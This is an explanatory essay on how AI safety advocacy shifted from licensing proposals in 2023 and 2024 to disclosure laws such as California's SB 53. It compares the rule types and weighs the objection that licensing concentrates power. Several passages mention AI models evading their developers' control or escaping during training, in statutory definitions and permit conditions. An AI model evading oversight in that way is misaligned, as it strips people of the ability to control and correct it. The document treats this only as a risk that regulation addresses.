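# The shift of AI safety advocacy from licensing to transparency proposals, 2023 to 2025

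## Who the safety advocates are and what kinds of rules they have asked for

In 2023, several prominent proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would have required companies to get government permission before releasing their most powerful models, and sometimes before training them. By 2025, the bills that AI safety groups backed in American states mainly required developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. In 2026, members of Congress revived part of the earlier approach with a bill that would let the government suspend a dangerous model. Between 2023 and 2025, the safety groups may have conceded to critics who feared a concentration of power, asked for whatever legislatures would pass, or changed their minds about what works.

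### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. CSIS found only three models above the threshold in estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026.

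Safety advocates focus on a subset of the harms AI might cause. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. The bills that advocates support address extreme cases of malicious use and malfunction. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover harms to privacy or employment.

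Some of this is still conjecture, but companies have begun to act on it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Safety advocates and AI companies

Safety advocates are the groups and individuals who campaign or do policy work to reduce these risks. Many of them signed a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories include ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how advanced AI could escape human control, signed as an individual. Organizations with much broader agendas also signed,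 including Consumer Reports and Common Cause. The signatories asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory, to let states go further than the federal minimum, and to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards.

These groups have not always wanted the same law. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington organization focused on catastrophic AI risk, published a bill in 2024 that was based on permits. A California Legislature analysis lists Encode and the Secure AI Project among the sponsors of SB 53, which does not include permits. A change in what the safety movement asks for can therefore mean that one group changed its position, or only that a different group wrote the proposal.

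A few state legislators are also safety advocates. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) speak for the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois statutes. In September 2026 they called on the leading laboratories to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development that outsiders could verify. They added that this would not replace government action.

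AI companies are distinct from safety advocates, even when they use the same terms. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, as CSIS recounts, and Anthropic later offered legislators its own transparency framework. Companies bear the costs of regulation and compete with one another under it, so their positions can change for reasons unrelated to what advocates believe. Companies and advocates split visibly in October 2026 over a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that safety advocates widely criticized the draft and judges it much weaker than the leading House bill.

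### Five kinds of rule, and one model

A hypothetical company has just finished training a model. The run took 3 × 10^26 operations and $200 million of computing. The company earns $2 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years. Its testers find that, without safeguards, the model can coach a novice through parts of making a dangerous pathogen. With safeguards, it usually refuses, but the testers disagree about whether that is good enough. The kind of law in force determines what the company must do next and who can stop it.

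Under a licensing regime, a company needs the regulator's approval before it can proceed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and detailed treatment of the options, describes a license to deploy that works much like drug approval. The developer must show that its model meets a set of safety standards, and the model stays off the market until the regulator agrees. The regulator could also require a license to develop, which the company would need before it began training. To get one, the company would have to show, for instance, that it could protect the model from theft. The argument for requiring a license this early is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that a company can use a model heavily internally without ever selling it. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) combined permits with hardware monitoring, liability reform and emergency powers.

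Under a blocking power, unlike under licensing, a company may release its model unless an official intervenes, and the official has to give reasons. The main example is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the company could challenge it in court. If a model's tests were inconclusive, a licensing agency could refuse the application, but the Secretary might be unable to show that the risk was imminent and so have no grounds for an order.

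Under a duty of care, a company must take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It first judges for itself what is reasonable, and it answers for that judgment afterwards. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, combined such a duty with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The imagined company would have had to test its model, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, install safeguards and then decide for itself whether to release the model. If it decided wrongly, the state Attorney General could have sued. A court would have considered, among other things, how the company's safety protocol compared with those of its competitors. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the computing cost, here $20 million, and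 30 percent, or $60 million, for a repeat violation. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and an injunction to halt the model, but a judge could have acted only after the state brought a case.

Third-party audits differ in what the outside auditor must determine. A compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its safety framework, the written plan for managing catastrophic risks, so a company with a weak plan can pass. An adequacy assessor judges whether the plan is good enough. According to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, the FRONTIER Act would require compliance audits of large developers and adequacy assessments only of very large ones. The imagined company is very large by the bill's measure, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so it would face both. Its adequacy assessor would be an independent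 verification organization, a private body that the government licenses. The model itself would not need a license. Neither kind of auditor could stop a release, but an assessor who saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The last kind of rule is the disclosure law, and SB 53 is the model case. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, by the day it releases a model, a report summarizing its risk assessments and their results. It must notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. It may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a well-founded fear of catastrophe to the Attorney General. No official can block a model's release, but SB 53 also requires the developer to follow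 its own framework. If the framework says the developer will never release a model with certain test results, releasing one would break the law and carry a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer could also change the framework first, provided it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Ranking the five by strength is a simplification, since a demanding adequacy assessment may constrain a company more than a vague duty of care. Legislators also mix them. SB 1047 contained a duty of care, annual audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and the FRONTIER Act combines blocking power with audits and disclosure. Advocates later changed which of these measures they pressed for, but none of the measures was new in 2025. *Frontier AI Regulation* had already listed disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection in 2023, alongside licensing, which it reserved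 for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate.

The concentration objection is the charge that safety rules would leave control of advanced AI with a few companies or with the state. Lawyers, security teams and test reports take up a larger share of a small firm's budget than a large one's, and a regulator who knows less than the industry tends to rely on the largest firms for expertise. An agency that decides who may build a powerful technology also holds considerable power itself, and may use it for purposes other than safety. *Frontier AI Regulation* conceded part of this objection in advance. It warned that poorly staffed regulators invite capture by the companies they oversee, acknowledged that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. The objection is strongest against licensing, where a refusal shuts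 a firm out altogether, and weakest against disclosure, where the worst outcome is a fine.

### Timeline, May 2023 to October 2026

- 16 May 2023: A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rules for AI. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July, cites statements from it in discussing licenses.
- 9 April 2024: The Center for AI Policy publishes its model bill, with permits at its center.
- 29 August 2024: SB 1047 completes its passage through the California legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it in September.
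- June 2025: An expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto recommends transparency, and New York legislators pass the RAISE Act.
- 29 September 2025: SB 53 becomes law in California. On the same day Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would set up a federal testing program for advanced AI.
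- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act in a lighter form. President Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model able to find software vulnerabilities by the thousand, and the White House begins to consider government review before release.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an executive order that makes such review voluntary.
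- 23 July 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act with members of both parties, as the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announces.
- 14 September 2026: Senate negotiators are working on a draft with a duty of care, power to block unsafe models and preemption, the overriding of state laws, reports Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By 29 September the talks have stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
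- 16 October 2026: Politico publishes Anthropic's draft bill.

### Concession, tactical retreat or change of belief

Each explanation of the shift predicts something different about which demands disappeared and whether they came back.

If the shift was a concession, advocates accepted at least part of the objection that their proposals would concentrate power, and redesigned them to meet it. They should then have changed the features that critics blamed for this, above all an agency's discretion over who may build a model and the costs that burden small firms most. They could have kept duties that fall only on the richest companies. If they dropped those too, some other pressure was probably at work.

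If the shift was a tactical retreat, advocates still wanted the stronger rules but asked for less because a governor, a legislature or the industry stood in the way. Their demands should then rise again when politics allow. A return to licensing itself would be the clearest sign of this. A return to blocking power alone would be weaker evidence, because advocates could have learned something from the objection in the meantime.

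If advocates changed their beliefs, they came to think disclosure was the better policy, or at least the right one to start with, perhaps because nobody yet knew enough to write the standards that a license would enforce. They should then still favor disclosure after the political obstacle to licensing is gone. The change should also show in the reasons they give, and those reasons are stronger evidence if they appeared before the defeat that made them convenient, or in writing meant for fellow advocates rather than legislators.

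Events can make these signs harder to interpret. The signatories of the ARI letter justified their demands by pointing to a summer of incidents involving AI agents and to whistleblowers' accounts. A group that sincerely preferred disclosure in 2025 could ask for binding standards in 2026 because the danger now looked greater. A renewed demand is good evidence of a tactical retreat only if the same people had wanted that power all along.

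## The licensing proposals of 2023 and early 2024

Two AI companies and several senators made the most prominent calls for licensing in 2023. A large group of researchers gave the idea conditional support that summer, and in April 2024 one safety group drafted a complete licensing bill.

### Who asked for licenses in May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and the more capable GPT-4 in March. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some capability threshold. Companies would have to test these models with outside help before releasing them, and publish the results. A broad group of experts and organizations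 would write and update the standards, and governments would work out how to apply licensing across borders.

Registration is much weaker than licensing, since a company only has to tell the government about its model. In his written statement, Altman left both options open and did not ask for a new agency. At the hearing he went further and proposed a U.S. or global agency, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). According to Fortune (2025), the agency would have licensed and audited models, a position far from the one he took before Congress two years later.

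Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury, which also noted calls for an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, praised Altman to reporters afterwards. However, *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, described licensing as the centerpiece of the testimony and argued that the proposal was not ready.

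Nine days later Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, endorsed Altman's call and added much of the detail. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed a new regulator that would license the most capable models and the data centers that train and run them. The regulator would start with a threshold based on computing power, which Microsoft considered an imperfect measure of what a model can do, then move to one based on capabilities. A developer seeking a license would have to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, bring in internal and external testers, and pass several checkpoints. Microsoft left governments to define the exact requirements, with its help.

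The idea of licensing data centers relied on the fact that a regulator can find a large data center more easily than a piece of software. OpenAI, for example, had developed GPT-4 on a Microsoft supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. The operator of a licensed data center would have to meet security standards, and might have to report any computing use large enough to be a major training run. Microsoft ran such data centers, so it had a commercial interest in what the license would require.

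Support also came from outside the industry. Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, called for a licensing regime covering both models and the computing behind them. *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes him and cites an April survey in which 70 percent of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. It also cites a survey in which 98 percent of 51 experts agreed that leading AI companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it. Agreement that companies should do these assessments does not imply support for requiring government approval.

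Google emphasized the role of existing regulators. In a paper that Microsoft quoted with approval, it recommended that governments direct the regulators of each sector to update their rules for AI. This recommendation is compatible with licensing a few very capable models but does not include it.

Altman and Microsoft spoke for companies, and Matheny for himself. Their statements show that licensing was a respectable idea in Washington, with support well beyond the people most worried about catastrophe. But they are not enough to conclude that the safety movement wanted licensing in 2023, or that Encode or the Secure AI Project, which later sponsored SB 53, had ever asked for it.

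### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023

Four months after the hearing, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for legislation called the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Its first item was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body.

The framework would have covered companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (its example was GPT-4) or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It contained no computing threshold. GPT-4 was already on sale, so the senators were proposing to license products that millions of people could use, along with many systems far less advanced than frontier models.

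A company would have had to register information about its models with the oversight body. To hold a license, it would also have had to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could have audited applicants and might have shared enforcement with state attorneys general. The senators wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff because regulators often come from the industry they oversee and later return to it.

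The framework did not specify when the body could refuse a license. It required a company to have the four programs but set no maximum level of risk for a model. It also gave no procedure for refusals or appeals and no amounts for penalties. An agency could have run the system as something like drug approval or as a registry, depending on how strict it was. The hypothetical company whose testers disagreed about its safeguards would have needed a license but could not have learned from the framework whether its test results were good enough to get one.

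The senators said more about liability for harm. Both the oversight body and private individuals could have sued a company if its models breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognized harms. Congress would also have made clear that Section 230, which shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI.

That same month, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) supported the licensing proposal as a sensible balance between public protection and innovation.

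### The argument for prior permission

Most products reach the market without a license. If they hurt people, courts award damages and regulators impose fines, and the prospect of both makes companies careful. Supporters of licensing have to explain why damages and fines would not be enough for AI.

*Frontier AI Regulation* gives the fullest explanation of the period. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, wrote it with 23 others from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They began with the limits of testing. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as its developer adds computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, and nobody can test for every task. Users keep finding new abilities after release, sometimes just by asking a model to reason step by step. A developer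 can therefore release a dangerous model without knowing it is dangerous.

Once a model is released, it may be impossible to take back. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, people had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites. Stanford researchers then used LLaMA to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. They withdrew their model over concerns about cost and safety, but the code for reproducing it stayed online. Neither model did catastrophic harm, but the two cases show that a developer can lose control of a model within days, after which a regulator has nobody it can order to stop.

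If such a model helped someone start an epidemic, a penalty would come too late. The damage might also exceed what the company could pay, and then the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough beforehand. The 24 authors wanted to regulate development only for models "that could cause such serious harms that ex post remedies will be insufficient". They had precedents for licensing development as well as deployment. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before even a test flight, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections.

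The argument from irreversible harm does not support every license proposed in 2023. When a facial recognition system leads to a wrongful arrest, the victim can sue a company that can pay. Requiring prior permission may still be wise in such a case, but it needs a different justification. The argument is also weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, since the developer can restrict it or switch it off when a problem emerges. The argument is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes or fails to protect.

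Licensing also requires the regulator to decide on a model before release, when it has the least information. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release. He also said that no company can anticipate every abuse or failure, and that learning from real use is critical to safety. If he was right, a regulator that relied on tests before release would approve some dangerous models and might refuse some harmless ones. One remedy is to make approval gradual, with release to a few users first and repeated tests afterwards. *Frontier AI Regulation* similarly proposes that developers run a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months and keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly, although they could withdraw only models they still controlled.

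### How firmly *Frontier AI Regulation* backs licensing

"Frontier AI Regulation", by Anderljung and 23 co-authors, argued firmly that companies could not regulate themselves and that governments would have to intervene. It was much more tentative about licensing, which it listed as one way to enforce safety standards. A less demanding option was to let a supervisory authority fine companies that broke the standards. The co-authors did not necessarily agree with every claim in the paper, so authorship alone does not show that all 24 contributors supported licensing.

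The design would cover models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, whether or not anyone had confirmed those capabilities. Because a company needs to know before training whether the rules will apply, the paper considered a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure that later appeared in SB 53. It cited the threshold's simplicity as an advantage but noted that better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing, so models below a fixed threshold would grow more dangerous over time.

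An applicant would have to demonstrate that it met the safety standards. The central one was a risk assessment with two parts, covering what dangerous things the model can do and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. Outside experts would check the work. The assessment would then place the model in one of four classes:

- If severe risk is extremely unlikely, the developer can release the model without special restrictions.
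- If the tests find no severe risk but leave real uncertainty, the developer can release it under careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer must add strong safeguards, such as checks on who its customers are.
- If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it must not deploy the model, and should consider deleting it.

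The hypothetical company's model, which is dangerous without its safeguards, belongs in the third class if those safeguards are reliable and in the fourth if they are not. The paper does not specify how much confidence in the safeguards is enough, or which agency would decide. For penalties, it lists tools that regulators use in finance and elsewhere, such as public naming, fines and the withdrawal of a license, with harsher punishment for the worst offenders.

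They also thought it was too early to start licensing. They wrote that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that it might become warranted only once models could cause severe harm. Evaluation methods were immature, and rules written too soon could lock in poor standards or hinder safety research. In the meantime, governments could help develop standards and start collecting more information about what companies were building.

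Advocates later defended disclosure laws in similar terms, as a way to learn enough to write better rules. Because some of that thinking was in print before California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, it is harder to dismiss as an excuse invented after the defeat. The researchers expected to need something stronger than disclosure as models improved, so their argument does not show that they preferred it as a permanent arrangement.

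They also listed drawbacks other than regulatory capture and the advantage to incumbents. Licensing could centralize power in the companies that held licenses, and corrupt or authoritarian governments, or narrow political interests, could abuse the power to constrain AI. Companies might move to countries with looser rules. An agency free to decide which capabilities count as dangerous might keep adding new ones. Licensing also assumed that training a dangerous model would remain very expensive. If millions of people could afford to do it, licensing a handful of developers would accomplish little, and governments would have to concentrate on how people use the models and on defending against misuse.

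### The Center for AI Policy's model bill, April 2024

The Center for AI Policy's bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, answered many of the questions that earlier proposals had left open. The Center invited congressional offices to use all or part of it. The Center's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presents the bill as corresponding to one part of an action plan by another organization, Gladstone AI. The blogger Zvi went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* and quoted its main definitions.

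The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years. The agency would have sorted AI systems into four tiers.

A low-concern system would be one without capabilities likely to pose a major security risk, which at first would include any system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations. Its developer would have no obligations to the agency. A system trained with 10^24 operations or more would normally be medium-concern, and its developer would have to register the training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any of a set of benchmarks, it would count as high-concern, and the developer would have to stop training and report it.

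Permits would have been required starting at the high-concern tier. This tier covered systems with at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, and also any system at or very near the frontier, on the ground that nobody yet understood the threats it might pose. The agency would have had 12 months to define an extremely high-concern tier and 30 months to set the conditions for deploying systems in it. Among other factors, it would have had to consider whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was safely aligned, which no developer of a large language model could have supplied.

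The hypothetical company's model would have fallen at least into the high-concern tier, and the company would have needed four separate permits, for its particular collection of hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment to a specified set of users. A substantial change to the model or the hardware would have required a new application. Developers of specialized tools such as fraud detectors could have used a fast-track form of less than two pages. When a critic charged that the bill would burden weather forecasting systems, the Center replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the bill explicitly exempted them.

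To get the training permit, the company would have had to state the most capable system it intended to build, explain why that system would be safe, and give a theory of how its abilities would develop. It would also have needed a plan for halting the run if its predictions proved wrong, and protection against the model escaping during training. To deploy the model, it would have needed evidence that the model was robustly aligned, plans to monitor it and shut it down, and an assessment of whether it could help with weapons or spread on its own. The agency could have added conditions, such as outside evaluations or mandatory insurance.

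Three human officials, whom the bill called AI Judges, would score the application within 60 days with help from private technical experts. They would be chosen at random from a pool appointed by the agency's head. They could approve the application, reject it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. A company that lost could appeal to a board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

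The bill defined the judges' procedure more clearly than the standard they would apply. The agency would write and update the scoring rules, and the judges could consider the applicant's resources and reputation. Zvi, who agreed with much of the bill, objected that a company could spend heavily on a system without knowing what score would get it approved. He thought more of the criteria should be fixed requirements, since an agency with this much discretion could favor insiders or punish a company that had annoyed it. But detailed requirements written into a statute in 2024 might soon have been obsolete, which gave the Center a reason to leave the criteria open.

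Anyone who trained a system after the agency had refused a permit, or who knowingly broke a permit's conditions, would have committed a felony, and Zvi gives the prison terms as 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier system without ever applying would have been only a misdemeanor, with six months to a year in jail. He pointed out that a developer who expected a refusal might therefore do better not to apply. Developers would also have faced strict liability for harm, so an injured person would not have had to prove negligence, and a developer could not have defended itself by showing that the model's misbehavior was unforeseeable.

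The bill's emergency powers were separate from its permits. The President could declare an emergency over an AI-related security risk for up to a year, and Congress would have to approve any extension. During that time the government could suspend permits, seize a model's weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. These are blocking powers in the sense of the FRONTIER Act of 2026, but much broader, since they could apply to every developer at once. The Center for AI Policy, at least, had asked in 2024 for both permits and the power to intervene after they were granted.

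### Disclosure within the licensing designs

All three designs also contained duties that lawmakers later enacted without the license.

| Duty | Senators' framework, 2023 | Researchers' paper, 2023 | Center for AI Policy's bill, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing catastrophic risk | Risk management program as a condition of the license | Risk assessments under common standards | Safety plans scored in each application | Published safety framework |
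| Incident reporting | Condition of the license, with a public database | Reports of serious accidents to the regulator | Reporting plan counts toward the permit | Notice to the state within 15 days |
| Information about models | Training data, limitations, accuracy and safety | Voluntary or mandatory disclosure | Training plans and test results for the agency | Published report with each new model |
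| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permission before release | Yes | For the highest-risk models | For high-concern systems | No |

The disclosure duties served different readers. The Office of Senator Blumenthal described information for users, companies that build on a model, and independent researchers. *Frontier AI Regulation* mainly addressed disclosure to regulators, who needed to understand the industry before writing rules for it. The paper warned that published details could help an adversary and recommended that agencies collect no more sensitive information than they needed. Microsoft combined its licensing proposal with a promise to publish an annual transparency report and support for a public registry of high-risk AI systems.

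Without a license requirement, regulators had less power to enforce the remaining duties. A licensing agency could hold a model back until the company answered questions about its risk assessment. It could also revoke the license of a company that neglected its incident reports, whereas under SB 53 such a company risks only a fine.

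## The objection that licensing would concentrate power

Critics of licensing answered Sam Altman's Senate testimony within weeks. On 30 May 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. By mid-July, an investor, two Princeton researchers, and Howard had each attacked licensing or rules like it.

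Critics used "concentration of power" to mean several different things. Some meant that compliance costs would drive out small developers, and some that licensed companies would control the licensing agency. Others meant that nobody could get a license for an openly released model, or that the state would gain a veto over who builds AI. These claims rest on different assumptions, and a drafter can fix one problem without fixing the others.

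### Compliance costs and small developers

Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, told senators in November 2023 that a restrictive licensing regime would turn a few dominant companies into "AI's gatekeepers". In his *AI Insight Forum* submission, Surman (2023) expected it to put start-ups, smaller firms and open-source developers at a disadvantage. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by a mostly Stanford group, gives the economic reasoning. Licensing raises production costs, which established firms can bear more easily, so the market becomes more concentrated.

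A fixed licensing cost would burden small developers more than large ones. If, hypothetically, a license required $2 million of testing, legal work and paperwork regardless of the model's size, it would add 2 percent to the bill of a developer spending $100 million on training. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard 2023) gave about that amount as the possible cost of training GPT-4. The same license would add 200 percent to the bill of a developer spending $1 million, which is slightly more than *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan 2023) estimated for Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time. A subsidy would have to cover $1.98 million of the $2 million to reduce the small developer's burden to 2 percent.

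This result depends on the cost being fixed. If it were 2 percent of the training budget, the small developer would pay $20,000 and have no special disadvantage. Real licensing costs would probably fall between these two cases, since every applicant needs a lawyer but more capable models need more testing.

The result also depends on small developers needing a license, and supporters of licensing usually said they would not. Altman, as quoted by Brookings, wanted an agency to license efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities", and the Center for AI Policy would at first have exempted systems trained with fewer than 10^24 operations. Falcon's developers used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days. At the chips' full rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, that is at most about 6 × 10^23 operations, so Falcon would not have needed a permit under the Center's proposal and would have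 been far below a threshold of 10^26. With such an exemption, only large developers pay for licensing, so the argument from fixed costs does not apply to most of the companies it was meant to protect.

The objection still holds for a company trying to train its first frontier model. That company would need the same license as OpenAI, without OpenAI's revenue or its experience with regulators. However, $2 million is trivial next to the sums it would already have to raise. Howard mentions a start-up, Inflection, that had just raised $1.3 billion and planned to spend most of it on chips. A long wait for approval could hurt much more, because a start-up must pay its staff while it has nothing to sell. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 2.8 years to review drug applications between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. An agency short of experts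 might not have met the 60-day deadline in the Center's bill.

Guha and colleagues also point to the drug industry, where bringing a new product to market cost a median of $1.141 billion. This figure covers all research and development, much of which a company would need to do even without a regulator. It shows that a heavily licensed industry can be very hard to enter, but not how much of the difficulty is due to licensing.

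Exemptions also become outdated as training gets cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the cost of training an image classifier to the same performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If the cost of matching a $100 million model's capabilities fell as quickly, a developer could reproduce them seven years later for about $2.3 million, and the imaginary license would nearly double that cost. An agency that licensed by capability would have to keep raising its threshold to spare small developers. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) raised a similar worry about California's bill, which did not require officials to update the computing thresholds as AI proved safe. But the same progress is also a reason to lower a fixed threshold, because it makes models below the threshold more dangerous, as *Frontier AI Regulation* had warned.

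Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a different exemption in July 2023. Their bill would have licensed only "dominant" platforms, defined by their monthly users and sales, so newcomers would not have needed a license. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. Exempting small companies protects competition, but a small company can still build a dangerous model.

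### Capture of the licensing agency

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) argued that AI companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors. He borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, in which "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society and "bootleggers" made fortunes selling it once it was illegal. In his version, the Baptists are people who fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel. He expected the bootleggers to win because he considered them cynical operators and the Baptists naive.

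This argument applies to licensing only if a license is worth more to the leading companies than it costs them, and if they can shape either the rules or the agency's decisions. Microsoft's proposal to license data centers, a business it was already in, makes the first condition plausible. Andreessen's evidence for the second is that the big banks grew much larger after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He does not show that the law caused this growth.

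The story also provides no way to distinguish a good rule with selfish supporters from a bad one. Andreessen accepted that he still had to answer the Baptists on the merits, and he argued that AI has no goals and will not come alive. That argument does not address misuse by people, a danger that motivated much of the case for licensing. He also had his own interests, as a partner in a firm that invests in technology start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he instead proposed letting large companies and start-ups build AI as aggressively as they could and letting open-source AI spread freely.

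Kapoor and Narayanan regarded the lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture already under way. They expected that if it succeeded, companies would have even more weight in policy debates and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. This kind of capture can happen without bribery or bad faith when an agency knows less than the companies it oversees, as any new AI agency would at first.

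Occupational licensing offers some evidence from outside AI. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations. They also cite a historical account in which licensing rules, combined with racist admissions policies at unions and professional schools, sharply reduced the number of African Americans in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing. Incumbents in those fields used licensing to keep people out, but they were thousands of practitioners protecting their jobs. A handful of fiercely competing AI companies might want different things from a regulator.

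Supporters of licensing took the risk of capture seriously. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested involving many interest groups in writing the rules, relying on independent expertise, rotating officials between roles, and making regulators wait before joining companies they had regulated. These measures, like the Center for AI Policy's proposed ban on senior officials owning AI stocks, reduce personal conflicts of interest. They do much less to reduce the companies' advantage in knowledge, and restrictions on employment may increase it, since in 2023 many of the people who understood frontier models worked for the companies that built them.

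### Openly released models

Howard read *Frontier AI Regulation* before it was published and wrote his essay as a critical review of it. Yo Shavit, who co-wrote the paper, helped him strengthen the critique. Howard focused on the difference between using a model through a service and having its weights. A company that runs a service can filter requests, watch for abuse and ban customers, but someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards by further training and use the model for anything.

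No developer of an open model can promise that it will stay safe after release, which a licensing agency is likely to require. Howard imagined two models trained in the same way on the same data, one closed and approved, the other open. The open model's developer could never offer the same safety guarantees. A law could therefore exclude open models without mentioning them, by requiring proof of safety after release.

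How much this matters depends on where the agency sets the boundaries between risk classes. In the safest of the four classes in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a developer could presumably publish the weights. For the next class, where tests found no severe risk but left real uncertainty, the paper suggested limits on transferring the weights to high-risk parties during the monitoring period. Because a developer cannot keep publicly downloadable weights from those parties, open release would have to wait, even for many models that later proved harmless.

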